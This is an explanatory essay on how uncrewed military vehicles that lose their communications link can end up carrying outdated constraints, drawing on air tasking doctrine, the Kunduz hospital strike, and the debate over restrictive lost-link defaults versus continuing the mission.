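# Outdated constraints on uncrewed vehicles: slow updates, air tasking cycles and lost communications

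## How constraints are written, sent and loaded

An uncrewed military vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that operates with nobody on board. Operators steer some remotely, minute by minute. Others follow a stored plan and need an operator only for certain decisions, such as releasing a weapon. Both kinds store constraints, which are rules their software will not break, for example to stay inside an operating area, keep out of a block of airspace, or not attack a hospital at given coordinates.

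The rules stored on the vehicle are copies. Staff at a headquarters keep the originals in orders and databases, and change them as troops advance, clinics open and airspace closes. Operators can send these changes to the vehicle while it has a working radio or satellite link. Jamming, terrain, distance or a failed component can cut that link, a state militaries call lost link. The vehicle then receives nothing, so as the originals change it may end up carrying an outdated constraint, one that differs from the rule now in force or from what the facts on the ground require.

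People who build, command and regulate uncrewed vehicles disagree about what one should do when it loses contact. Some would reduce its permissions, some would have it finish the job in its last orders, and others would treat rules about hospitals differently from rules about airspace corridors. All these views depend on assumptions about how rules are loaded onto the vehicle and how quickly new ones can follow. Update times vary widely, even within one headquarters, which can take three days to plan a sortie but redirect it in minutes.

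### The rules on board and who issues them

Many of a vehicle's onboard constraints begin as control measures, which are lines, areas and corridors that a commander sets to separate or coordinate forces and their fire. The most detailed published procedures cover American and NATO aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) sorts the measures into seven categories, four of which matter most to an armed vehicle. Airspace coordinating measures mark corridors and closed zones. Fire support coordination measures let forces engage targets quickly without hitting their own side. Manoeuvre control measures are lines of responsibility between ground units. Air defence measures help defenders detect, identify and engage enemy aircraft and missiles, and a friendly vehicle that strays across one risks being fired on by the defenders.

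Ground commanders normally set the manoeuvre lines, but requests for airspace measures go up the chain of command. According to *Airspace as a Weapon*, from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, units nominate the measures they want, their component headquarters forward the nominations, and the airspace control authority settles the conflicts and publishes the result. That authority is the commander responsible for airspace across the theatre, who in American practice is nearly always the commander of the air component.

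The fire support coordination line (FSCL) is a fire support measure that affects aircraft more than most. The land commander draws it ahead of the troops and moves it as they advance. Anyone planning an air attack short of the line must first coordinate with that commander, while aircraft have more freedom to attack beyond it. An air support operations center, an Air Force team that normally works inside an Army division's command post, directs air missions short of the line and updates supporting aircraft on targets and threats.

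The no-strike list names places, such as hospitals and schools, that nobody may attack because law or policy protects them. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the operation, approves this list and a restricted target list, which covers targets that forces may attack only under stated conditions. Most control measures have a start and an end time, but a hospital's protection continues after the day's orders expire.

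Special instructions accompany the daily orders and cover radio frequencies, identification procedures, when to keep transmitters silent, and how to pass from one controller to another. Pilots can read these as prose, but a vehicle's software can enforce only what somebody has turned into a line, a time or a number. Some instructions that constrain a crewed aircraft may therefore never become constraints on board an uncrewed one.

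### The air tasking cycle

The vehicle flies under an air tasking order (ATO), which assigns missions to aircraft, normally for 24 hours. Staff at an air operations center, the headquarters that plans and runs the air campaign, produce a new one every day. *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (U.S. Air Force, 2016) divides the work into six stages: setting objectives and guidance, developing targets, choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, producing and sending the order, executing it, and assessing the results. Detailed planning generally starts 72 hours before the order takes effect.

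Take an order for a Thursday, with the division of labour in the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024). On Monday a strategy division writes the air operations directive, which gives the air commander's guidance for that day's flying. On Tuesday a targeting team gathers nominations from the other components and ranks them in a draft target list, working with the no-strike list and the restricted target list at hand. Another team matches aircraft to targets in a master air attack plan. On Wednesday a production team turns the plan into the order and sends it out, while airspace planners issue the matching airspace control order, or ACO, which lists the airspace control measures in force and their times. On Thursday a separate combat operations division takes over and runs the day. Assessment follows and usually takes many more days,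 because reports come in slowly. (The weekdays tidy things up: the stages overlap and staff repeat some of them.)

Since a new order starts every day and each one takes most of a week, several are always in progress. On that Thursday the center is working on five: it is executing Thursday's order, producing Friday's, planning Saturday's in detail, setting the strategy for Sunday's and assessing Wednesday's. The U.S. Air Force manual also gives five, while the service's older tasking doctrine gives "at least five" because assessments accumulate.

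The Center for Army Lessons Learned gives 72 to 96 hours for planning an air tasking order, the figure most often quoted for the cycle. Planning that starts 72 hours before the order takes effect starts 96 hours before it expires, so a sortie late in that 24-hour period flies on guidance that is nearly four days old. The cycle takes this long because ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, aircrews need time to plan and then fly in from distant airfields, and the other components must fit their own plans to the same day. The U.S. Air Force gives a wider range of 44 to 96 hours and lets each theatre set its own length.

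Air Force tasking doctrine holds that aircraft can strike a target within minutes of the information becoming available, through dynamic targeting. This follows the same steps as any other attack (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) in far less time. The Air Force calls it a misperception that a target must wait three days. A small cell in the combat operations division handles dynamic targets. A target duty officer works out precise coordinates and checks for likely harm to civilians. The cell's chief compares the possible attacks and recommends one, the chief of combat operations or someone more senior approves it, and a coordinator sends the tasking to control posts over Link 16, a military radio data network. Dynamic retasking means giving a vehicle a new target or mission in this way after the day's order has gone out.

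It takes three or four days to get a planned sortie into the air, but only minutes to change what an available aircraft does. An aircraft already in flight can be redirected only if it can receive the change, so an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its link is left with what the slower planning process produced.

Long-range bombers based outside the theatre may already be flying when the center publishes the order that covers their time over the target. The U.S. Air Force requires that they get the latest draft and every later update that affects them. A vehicle in that position takes off with provisional rules and depends on its communications link to receive the final ones.

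### One change on its way to the vehicle

Suppose an artillery unit wants a block of airspace closed to aircraft while it fires rockets through it. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), the unit's commander submits a request in a standard message format. A joint airspace coordination centre compares the request with the others, resolves any conflicts and issues the closure in an ACO. NATO wants the order issued well before it takes effect, so that people have time to extract the parts that concern them and pass them on.

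If the request misses the daily order, staff can still publish a change to the order. In an American center, the planning division handles conflicts until publication, and the combat operations division does so afterward. The chief of combat operations approves changes to the ATO and the ACO. The U.S. Air Force allows changes as needed or at set intervals, and they come more often when the fighting is intense.

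The closure may come with a procedure, such as a frequency on which aircraft must call before they come near. The expert responsible for the subject checks the procedure's wording and gives it to the staff who compile the special instructions, who include it in their next release. A squadron can therefore receive a closed zone and the procedure for approaching it in different documents at different times.

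The production team keeps a list of addressees for the ATO and collects receipts where it can. A receipt shows that the unit has the order, but not which constraints are loaded on the vehicle. The center also prepares a communications plan with primary, alternate, contingency and emergency routes, so that its orders still reach the units if a network goes down.

The unit does the last part. Its planners take the relevant lines from the ATO, the ACO and the special instructions, add the target data and no-strike coordinates, and convert it all into shapes, heights and times that the vehicle's software can read. They write the result to a file called the mission data load, which a technician transfers to the vehicle by cable, memory cartridge or local network. The load is a copy of a copy, and its own cutoff is the time when the planners stopped taking in changes.

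Until take-off, a late change can still be entered by hand, though reopening the load may delay the launch. After take-off, changes can reach the vehicle only by radio link. Some munitions can now also receive data by radio after release, and the U.S. Air Force issues a supplement to the ATO for these network-enabled weapons.

Some rules never appear in the documents. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that operational necessity may rule out an ACO change in urgent cases, and that control agencies must then sort out the conflicting measures in real time. For a while, a zone closed this way is communicated only by radio, so even a perfect data load made a minute before take-off would miss it.

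### Where the copy goes wrong

A constraint on board a vehicle can be out of date because the original is wrong. If a charity opened a clinic yesterday and nobody told the staff who keep the no-strike list, the clinic is missing from the list and from every copy, including those on vehicles with a perfect link. Only better information from the ground can fix this.

The original may also be right while the update is still on its way. Somebody has approved the change, but it is waiting for the next release, for a planner to convert it, or in a message queue. This delay ends on its own, and a headquarters can shorten it with more staff or better software.

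In the third case, the update is ready but the vehicle cannot receive it. Headquarters cannot shorten this delay, which lasts until the link comes back. The vehicle's designers and planners must therefore decide before it leaves what it will do in the meantime. The dispute over what an unreachable vehicle should do is about this case, and arguments that rely on evidence from the other two go wrong.

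An attack by a crewed aircraft is a well-documented example of how the causes combine. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital that the charity Doctors Without Borders ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the U.S. military's no-strike list, as PBS reported in *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. But the plan on the aircraft's computers did not include the list, according to The Washington Times (2016). One officer told investigators they had seen a sheet of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the strike. The official report described the list as "available but not considered".

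The crew then took off 69 minutes early, which left no time to load more mission information. Crews normally received further information in flight, but a communications system on board failed after take-off and hindered the transfer of data, according to a U.S. Department of Defense lessons-learned briefing on the attack. The crew therefore went without the missing information for the whole flight.

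The missing list was one of several errors that night, and the crew could still speak to people on the ground, which an uncrewed vehicle without a link cannot do. But the case shows that known coordinates can fail to reach an aircraft within two days when nobody is responsible for sending them. General Joseph Votel, then head of U.S. Central Command, said afterwards that the military would require crews to have such data pre-loaded, the Press Herald reported. Pre-loading would fix the missing list, but it would not help a hospital added to the list after takeoff.

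### Tightening and loosening changes

A change to a constraint can tighten or loosen it. A tightening change forbids something the vehicle was allowed to do, as when a clinic is added to the no-strike list or a commander closes a corridor. A loosening change allows something that was forbidden, as when the corridor reopens. A vehicle that misses a tightening change may do something that is now prohibited, while one that misses a loosening change holds back unnecessarily and loses time, wastes fuel or misses a target.

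Whether a change tightens or loosens a constraint depends on whose permissions are in question. When a land commander moves the FSCL forward, towards the enemy, a strip of ground that used to lie beyond the line now lies short of it. Aircraft that could attack there freely must now coordinate first, while the commander's artillery can fire into the strip with less consultation than before. An aircraft that misses the change risks attacking friendly troops who may not have been there an hour earlier, and it may fly through artillery fire.

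A vehicle with no link cannot coordinate before attacking, as a pilot with a radio easily can. Unless somebody arranged the attack in advance, a requirement to coordinate first therefore amounts to a ban.

### What vehicles do when the link goes

Designers and planners usually choose between three routines for a lost link, and often combine them. In the return routine, the vehicle flies home or to another safe place along a route that planners stored before launch. In the loiter routine, it circles a set point, sometimes after climbing to get a clearer line to the antenna, and waits for the link to come back. In the continue routine, it carries on with the mission in its data load. A common sequence is to wait briefly in case the link recovers, loiter for a set period, and then return.

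A vehicle that loses communications still depends on its stored constraints, whichever routine it follows. If it returns home, the airspace along its route may have changed since it flew out. If it loiters, someone else may have since reserved the airspace it occupies. It depends on the stored constraints most if it continues its mission, because its boundaries, control measures and no-strike list must then all be correct.

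Other airspace users depend on the routine too. Where controllers can track every aircraft and speak to it, they use what doctrine calls positive control. Elsewhere they use procedural control, under which everyone keeps to published areas, heights and times. A vehicle that has lost its link cannot take instructions, so the published arrangement is all that separates it from other users, and they are safe only if it follows that arrangement. NATO therefore includes loss of communications among the matters planners should consider in the airspace control plan, the standing document behind the daily ACOs.

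### A strike vehicle out of contact from 07:00

In an invented example, an uncrewed strike aircraft takes off at 06:00 with a mission data load that was current at 05:30. Nothing relevant to its mission changes before 07:00, so the data on board is still correct when the link fails. The aircraft is programmed to continue without the link, and it reaches its target at 08:15.

| Time | Event | Effect on what the vehicle may do | Copy on board at 08:15 |
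|---|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | Planners close the data load | | |
| 06:00 | Take-off | | |
| 07:00 | Link lost | | |
| 07:20 | A clinic joins the no-strike list | Tightens | No clinic on the list |
| 07:40 | The land commander moves the FSCL forward | Tightens | Line in its old place |
| 07:50 | A closed zone reopens | Loosens | Zone still closed |
| 08:15 | Arrival at the target | | |

When the vehicle arrives, its stored data list the clinic as an unprotected building, show the strip between the old FSCL and the new one as ground where it may attack without coordinating, and mark as closed a zone that has been open for 25 minutes. The first two errors could lead to an attack that the rules now forbid, while the third can only make the vehicle take a detour or miss a target. All three are harmless if the target is far from the clinic, beyond the new line and clear of the zone.

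A working link would not have fully solved the problem. If each change took 15 minutes to get from approval to the vehicle, all three would have been on board by 08:05, ten minutes before the vehicle arrived. If each took 30 minutes, the clinic update would have been on board by 07:50 and the new line by 08:10, but the reopened zone not until 08:20, five minutes too late. And if the clinic had been treating patients since the previous evening, the list itself was wrong until 07:20, as was the copy on every vehicle in the theatre.

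The choice of routine also matters. If the planners had chosen return, the vehicle would have turned back at 07:00, been home at about 08:00 if it retraced its route, and never come near the clinic. It would also have abandoned a target that, as far as anyone could tell at 07:00, was lawful to attack.

At 08:15, the vehicle's stored list, line and zone are the same as they would be if no rule had changed that morning. The only sign that they may be outdated is the time on its clock, which is 75 minutes after the link failed and two hours and 45 minutes after the planners closed the load.

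## The case for tightening constraints when contact is lost

The strike aircraft in the example could not detect which of its constraints were outdated, but it could measure how long it had been out of contact. Some designers and lawyers think this is reason enough for a vehicle to cut back its own permissions after a set period without contact, whether or not any rule has changed. Under such a built-in rule, called a restrictive default, the vehicle is permitted to do less than its last orders allowed.

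### Why permission should lapse

A commander authorizes an armed vehicle to attack based on what the staff know at that moment about where the troops are, which buildings are hospitals and who is using the airspace. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, distinguishes this legal authority from what he calls the permission state, the set of actions that the software may carry out without fresh human input. The vehicle carries only the permission state, while the authority stays with people, who keep learning about the situation after take-off.

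While the link works, the absence of a new order indicates that the old one stands, unless a change is still on its way. Once the link fails, the vehicle receives nothing whether the commander still wants the attack or has spent the past hour trying to call it off. On this view, permission to use force should therefore expire when the commander's current knowledge can no longer reach the weapon.

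The other half of the argument compares the two possible mistakes. Nobody can undo a strike on a clinic, but a commander can often order a missed strike again the next day. A little algebra shows how much depends on "often". Let V be the value of a successful strike, L the harm done by a wrongful one, q the chance that some change since the last update has made the strike wrongful, and r the chance that a later strike would do the same job. Striking now is worth (1 − q)V − qL on average. Waiting is worth rV, provided the later strike goes in with current constraints. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

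q > (1 − r)V / (V + L).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful strike does 19 times as much harm as a successful one does good. If waiting means losing the target for good, the vehicle should hold fire once q passes 5%. If commanders can repeat four missed strikes in five, it should hold fire once q passes 1%. A bridge will be there tomorrow and a mobile missile launcher may not, so the same silence can justify holding fire in one case and not in the other. (The sum is a guide for someone choosing a default under uncertainty. It gives no licence to attack a clinic that the commander knows about.)

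An uncrewed aircraft may be out of contact for hours, whereas an artillery shell flies for a minute or so towards a point that somebody chose. This difference weakens the objection that every weapon acts on old knowledge, and that nobody thinks a gunner's authority lapses while a shell is in the air, even though it cannot be called back either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, reasons similarly about weapons that pick their own targets. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whoever activates such a weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes, and that this is possible only under strict limits.

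That reasoning supports something narrower than ending permissions automatically when contact is lost. A commander who decides in advance what the vehicle may do without a link for the next 40 minutes bases that decision on current knowledge. The permission is hardest to defend when it continues beyond the period the commander considered.

### A ladder of restrictions

"More restrictive" constraints range in severity from keeping a vehicle slightly farther from a hospital to making it destroy itself.

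| Rung | What the vehicle does without contact | Error it guards against | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | Keeps further away from stored lines and protected sites | A line that has moved a little | The site being on the stored list |
| Fewer target types | Attacks only a short list, such as radars and tanks | A target that has gone back to civilian use | Nothing new beside the target |
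| Smaller area | Stops attacking in parts of its area, such as the strip nearest friendly troops | Changes where planners expected them | Planners having guessed the right places |
| No weapons release | Flies and observes but does not fire | Any wrongful strike by its own weapons | Stored airspace data |
| Loiter | Circles a set point and waits | Changes further along its route | That airspace staying free |
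| Return | Flies home by a stored route | Changes around the target | The route staying open |
| Self-neutralise | Disables its weapon or destroys itself | Later use, drift or capture | A safe place to come down |

Designers can tie the rungs to time. A vehicle might widen its margins after ten minutes of silence, stop releasing weapons after 30 and turn for home after an hour. Each is an expiry time, the point after the last confirmed update when the vehicle stops relying on a stored constraint or permission. Not every vehicle can use every rung. Many loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they dive onto a target and explode, cannot land, so they self-neutralise instead of returning.

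Oktenli wants software to withdraw only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, rather than tighten every constraint at once. He also wants planners to design a minimum set of useful functions beforehand. A weapon no longer permitted to engage might still navigate, sense, track a target, relay data or return. Some types of target could stay eligible if several independent onboard sensors confirm them, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

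He is more concerned with how a vehicle returns to looser constraints. Software that restores full permission as soon as one reading improves can switch back and forth between firing and not firing as the link flickers, which he calls permission flapping. His rule is to restrict permissions immediately and restore them deliberately. One good reading should not cancel 30 seconds of corrupted ones, and a restored permission should last only while the evidence that justified it still holds. He offers this as a design principle, without test results, and lets the recovery conditions vary with the weapon and mission.

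### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the 1950s, the U.S. Air Force's Strategic Air Command ran its nuclear bombers on a restrictive default it called positive control, a term unrelated to the positive control of airspace. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958, describes the rule. Before launch, crews learned of a point on their war route at which they would turn round and fly home unless they had received the "go" word. Because they didn't need a recall order, a broken radio or a destroyed headquarters would have had the same result as a decision not to attack.

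The Air Force wanted the rule because it made the force more usable. Warning of an attack was poor, decisions were slow and nobody had standing authority to launch the bombers on alert, so they might have been caught on the ground. Unlike missiles, bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and return if it proved false. When the chief of staff wrote, he had already ordered Strategic Air Command to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency, starting on 1 March 1958. A restrictive default rules out some missions, but it can also let a commander send vehicles out earlier than would otherwise be acceptable.

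The drawback was that some bombers would have turned back by mistake in a real war. In peacetime tests over the previous few months, the go word had reached 95% of the aircraft, and the Air Force expected better equipment to bring the figure close to 100%. At 95%, one bomber in 20 would have missed it, and jamming or attacks on transmitters could have made that share much larger.

Crews could find out whether their radios worked before they reached the turning point. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, B-52s on an airborne alert exercise in late 1958 received frequent test messages that needed no answer, while a different version of the message would have committed them to combat. The test messages let crews tell whether they had been sent no order or their radio had failed, although the rule required them to return home in either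 case.

Positive control is an imperfect precedent for today's vehicles. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a press account of the system, described several checks on the go order and a further confirming order before a bomber proceeded. The order could then be reversed at any time until the bombs fell, but only by radio. If a crew received a valid order, passed the turning point and then lost its radio, the published rule had no provision for turning it back. The strike aircraft in the example is closer to that bomber than to one still waiting for the order, because it already had its orders when the link failed at 07:00. The stakes are also higher with nuclear weapons, where L in the inequality above is so large that almost any doubt justifies turning back. That is not true of a small bomb aimed at a radar.

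### Air defence units that lose contact

Air defenders have long used a scale called weapons control status to tighten or loosen permission to fire. Under weapons free, a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under weapons hold, only in self-defence or on a direct order.

American joint doctrine uses the term "autonomous operation" for how a unit operates after losing all communications with higher headquarters. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets. The definition does not move the unit to weapons hold, so a headquarters that wants its batteries to tighten their constraints when cut off has to tell them in advance.

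This precedent therefore supports a restrictive default less than it may seem to, and in one respect it supports the opposite, because authority passes down to the battery when contact fails. But that authority passes to an officer who has a crew, a radar picture and some sense of what headquarters would want, and an uncrewed aircraft has no such person on board. Supporters of tightening can fairly argue that permission should shrink when nobody is present to take over the responsibility. Opponents can answer that the officer's judgement could be written into the vehicle's orders beforehand, and much of the disagreement about commander's intent is over whether that is possible.

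### Keeping armed vehicles within reach

A stricter version of this view would rule out, before take-off, sending an armed vehicle anywhere updates cannot reach it. Its premise comes from campaigners against autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told government experts in Geneva that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. If that control includes the power to stop an attack, people lose it when the link to the weapon fails. One delegation at the talks, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

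Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked governments to negotiate binding prohibitions and controls. It is the campaign's most recent joint appeal, issued on 12 November with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. The rule "never send an unreachable weapon" is an inference from that appeal, and it depends on how much control counts as meaningful. Turkey rejects a strict standard. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control in the experts' text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

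The ICRC wants a human user to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, to the maximum extent feasible. It does not call for a ban on weapons that cannot be contacted, but it says that where such control is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself. Its lawyers add that fitting such a device does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and that if a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the rules may require the commander to use it.

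The self-neutralising rung has a precedent in a 1907 treaty on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. The ICRC cites the treaty because it required mines to become harmless when the user had lost control of them. Unanchored mines had to do so within an hour of that loss, which amounts to an expiry time.

Other ICRC proposals match the lower rungs. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for limits on target types, geographic scope, duration, situations and scale of use, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, asks states to restore a clause that would confine these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The reason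 is that information about other targets can become outdated. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike, whereas a warship does not change in this way. A weapon therefore needs fewer updates from headquarters when fewer of its targets can change status.

These proposals concern weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The strike aircraft falls outside the ICRC's definition if planners chose its target and it only navigates there and attacks, however long it has been out of contact. The proposals are also not in force. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but gave no mandate for a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

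Even a state that adopted the strict rule would need a ladder for vehicles that lose contact after launch. Planners can refuse to send a vehicle into an area with no coverage, but they cannot guarantee that coverage will last.

### When the restrictive choice is the dangerous one

Critics of restrictive defaults object that doing less is not always safer. Flying home is the clearest example. Suppose that on the morning of the strike an artillery unit had a block of airspace on the aircraft's route home closed from 07:30 to 08:00. An aircraft that turned back at 07:00 would enter the block at about 07:40, during the rocket fire, with a stored map that showed clear sky.

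Headquarters can do something about this, because it knows roughly when it lost contact and which routine the vehicle follows. If planners publish lost-link routes as control measures, staff who receive the artillery's request can see the conflict and delay the firing or move the block. These measures take airspace away from everyone else, and they fail if the people handling the request do not know that a vehicle is out of contact. Predictability helps more than restriction here, because a vehicle that reliably continued along a published route would give staff the same information.

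Holding fire can lead to deaths on the vehicle's own side. An uncrewed gun that protects a ship from missiles would leave the ship undefended if it went to weapons hold whenever someone jammed its radio. Such defences suit a separate rule, because their targets are missiles, whose status doesn't change, and because a person nearby supervises many of them. Oktenli likewise expects a short-range defence under mass attack to need different recovery conditions from a loitering munition near civilians.

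The choice is harder when ground troops are counting on an aircraft's support. The enemy may overrun them if the aircraft holds fire, but the aircraft may hit them if it fires using outdated positions. No default removes both dangers, and a planner who prohibits weapons release on such a mission accepts the risk that the troops will be overrun in order to avoid hitting them.

Margins can also add up until they rule out every route. Suppose, in another invented example, that a corridor 4 km wide runs between two closed zones. One planner keeps the aircraft 0.5 km from each edge to allow for navigation error, and another adds 1.5 km to that margin for every hour without an update. Both rules are sensible, but after one hour they require the aircraft to stay 2 km from each edge, which leaves a corridor of zero width. An aircraft that lost its link at 07:00, loitered for half an hour and reached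 the corridor on its way home at 08:15 would have no permitted path through it, even though the airspace had been open all along.

The remedy is to let the software give up margins in a set order while keeping the stored boundary as a hard limit. The aircraft would then fly down the middle of the corridor. Designers have to choose the order before launch and test the rules together, because each margin looks harmless when checked alone.

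The objection is strongest against rules about movement, since an aircraft out of contact still has to fly somewhere. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing weapons, except where other people depend on those weapons for protection.

### The ladder on the morning of the strike

The example needs a few more invented details to show what each rung would have done. The target is a radar 3 km beyond the old FSCL. The land commander moved the line 5 km forward, so the radar now lies 2 km short of it, where an aircraft without a link may not attack. The new clinic is 400 metres from the radar.

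Widening the margins under the corridor rule would not have stopped the attack. At 08:15 the rule requires the aircraft to stay about 2.4 km from every stored line and listed site. The radar is 3 km from the old FSCL, so the rule allows the attack. The clinic is not on the stored list, so it has no margin to widen. The same formula closes the aircraft's way home but does not protect anyone at the target.

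Limiting the aircraft to military objectives by nature would not have helped either, because a radar is one. That limit protects against a change in the target, but that morning the radar's surroundings changed. The ICRC therefore pairs its limit on targets with a limit on where the weapon may be used, allowing only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

A smaller area would have worked if the planners had considered the troops' planned advance that morning. They could have barred attacks within 10 km of the old line once contact was lost. That would have spared the clinic too, but only by luck, since a clinic 15 km beyond the line would not have been protected.

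If the aircraft is barred from releasing weapons, it arrives at 08:15, observes the radar and does not fire. It can bring its pictures home for a later strike. Returning at 07:00 also avoids the wrongful attack, but the aircraft would get no pictures and might have to fly through the artillery's rockets. Self-neutralising would prevent the attack too, but it would lose a reusable aircraft when locking the weapon is enough.

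Loitering gives the aircraft a chance to recover the mission. Suppose it circles from 07:00, the link returns at 07:45, and each change still takes 15 minutes to get from approval to the vehicle. The clinic update, approved at 07:20, arrives as soon as the link returns, but the new FSCL, approved at 07:40, is not ready to send until 07:55. If the link drops again at 07:50 and the software has already restored full permission, the aircraft makes its 75-minute flight and reaches the radar at about 09:00 with the clinic on its list but the old FSCL still in place.

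## The case for carrying on without contact

Every step on the ladder treats lost contact as a reason to do less. Two groups reject that. One argues that a vehicle's last valid orders stand until they end, so a broken link changes nothing. The other argues that a broken link should give the vehicle, or whoever commands it locally, more freedom to decide how to reach the commander's goal. People call both approaches "continuing the mission", although only the first makes the vehicle easy to predict.

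### Orders that stand until they end

An order normally stays valid until its period runs out or somebody cancels it. The strike aircraft in the example took off with a route, arrival time and target that staff had checked and a senior officer had approved. Nobody had cancelled these orders when the link failed at 07:00. An aircraft that follows its last orders still has a time limit, but the limit comes from the order, which may run to the end of the day, rather than from the last confirmed update.

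Early military aircraft had to carry on without contact. Commanders gave their instructions before take-off and could do little to change them afterwards, until better radio and radar made closer direction possible. The LeMay Center's *The Air Tasking Order*, a paper from the U.S. Air Force's doctrine staff, traces today's daily order to American commanders' plans for the St. Mihiel offensive of 1918, which involved 1,476 aircraft from five nations.

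Missiles without a data link still fly to their targets without contact. A cruise missile can fly for over an hour, much longer than an artillery shell, towards a building that planners chose before launch. Nobody expects it to turn back just because the people who launched it can no longer reach it.

The missile's commander, however, knows at launch that nothing can stop it, so they must judge the whole flight in advance. The commander who sent the strike aircraft expected to send corrections on the way, and may have approved the target assuming that somebody could still call off the attack at 08:00. The comparison with the missile holds only if planners assess each target as though the link will fail. Otherwise, an aircraft that carries on is making an attack that nobody approved for those circumstances.

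In current wars, drones that carry on without contact often do so for only seconds. In Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, jamming routinely cuts the operator's link and automated guidance finishes the attack. The operator's role often ends after locking onto the target, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A no-strike list is very unlikely to change in that time, but the strike aircraft has to carry on without contact for 75 minutes.

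### Who else depends on the vehicle's path

Aircraft on the same order share tankers, bases, communications and rescue crews. The LeMay Center warns that when forces depend on one another this closely, one unit's decision can cause widespread, compounding problems for the rest. Other crews may have timed their flights around the 08:15 strike, so an aircraft that drops out would disrupt them too.

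People also need to stay out of the silent aircraft's way, which is easier if they can predict its path. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012) studied this problem for civil airspace above 18,000 feet in their George Mason University graduate project, *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, sponsored by MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation. They found that lost-link routines differed between manufacturers and between operators. A controller could therefore know that an aircraft had lost its link without knowing whether it would follow its flight plan, circle or hold its heading.

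They first modelled whether a controller would notice the lost link before the aircraft manoeuvred. An earlier MITRE experiment had timed controllers' reactions to a warning that flashed on a simulated radar display. The team fitted a curve to those times, which gives the chance that a controller needs more than t seconds to notice:

P(t) = exp[−((t − 3) / 56.7)^1.14]

In the sample procedure, the aircraft made its first manoeuvre three minutes after the warning began. At that point (t = 180) the formula gives 2.6%, which matches the team's 200,000 simulated trials. At t = 60 it gives 37%, so an aircraft that turned for home after one minute would surprise more than a third of controllers. Staying on the planned route avoids this because the aircraft makes no unexpected first manoeuvre.

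The team then used a MITRE tool that simulates a controller keeping traffic apart. Four aircraft, one of them uncrewed, converged at 35,000 feet. When the uncrewed aircraft was silent but its next move was known, the simulated controller kept other traffic five nautical miles away. When its next move was unknown, the distance rose to 15 nautical miles, which covers nine times the area, and the vertical gap doubled. The tool could then no longer keep all the aircraft apart. The uncrewed aircraft flew the same flight plan in every run, and only the uncertainty about its path changed.

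This is modest evidence. The 15 miles came from interviews about what a prudent controller would probably do, and the team staged only one conflict. The tool also shifts many aircraft slightly, whereas a person would move a few further. By one measure of workload, the uncrewed aircraft that obeyed instructions caused the most work. A later NASA simulation, *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, used more realistic traffic, flying simulated lost-link approaches to a Texas airport among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights and counting how many aircraft came too close. Military controllers face another difficulty because an aircraft over enemy territory is unlikely to broadcast that it has lost its link.

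Predictability is a reason to follow any routine that everyone knows, including a return home by a published route. Carrying on has the practical advantage that other units already have the route and times in the day's orders, whereas planners have to publish a return route separately.

### Three days of orders in hand

In November 2025 the US Air Force's 23rd Wing, from Moody Air Force Base in Georgia, held Mosaic Tiger 26-1, an exercise in operating from scattered bases that might lose supplies, reinforcements and communications. The exercise included a plan for flying on old orders. Air Force Times' *Air Force practices operating from cut off bases in fierce future war* (2025) reported that airmen practised how they would keep combat flights going with little or no contact with higher command.

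In the original release, Moody Air Force Base's *Moody AFB demonstrates airpower sustainment without communication during Mosaic Tiger 26-1*, leaders of one part of the wing only discussed a hypothetical loss of contact with the air operations center. A squadron's director of operations said the squadron could fall back on a published air tasking order for the next three days. Lieutenant Colonel David Pool, who commanded the group, said that in an outage "nothing changes for me", because he knew the commander's intent and the limits he had to work within. Neither described a unit that had flown for 72 hours without new direction.

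The exercise is therefore evidence of what experienced commanders intend to do, but it doesn't show how well three-day-old orders would work. Since each order covers one day, a squadron with three days of orders presumably has plans for the later days that the center would normally still be revising.

The squadron would also have lost contact only with its headquarters, whereas an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link has no contact with anyone. The squadron's members could still talk to one another and to neighbouring units, and a pilot on the way to a target might hear from a controller or see that troops had moved.

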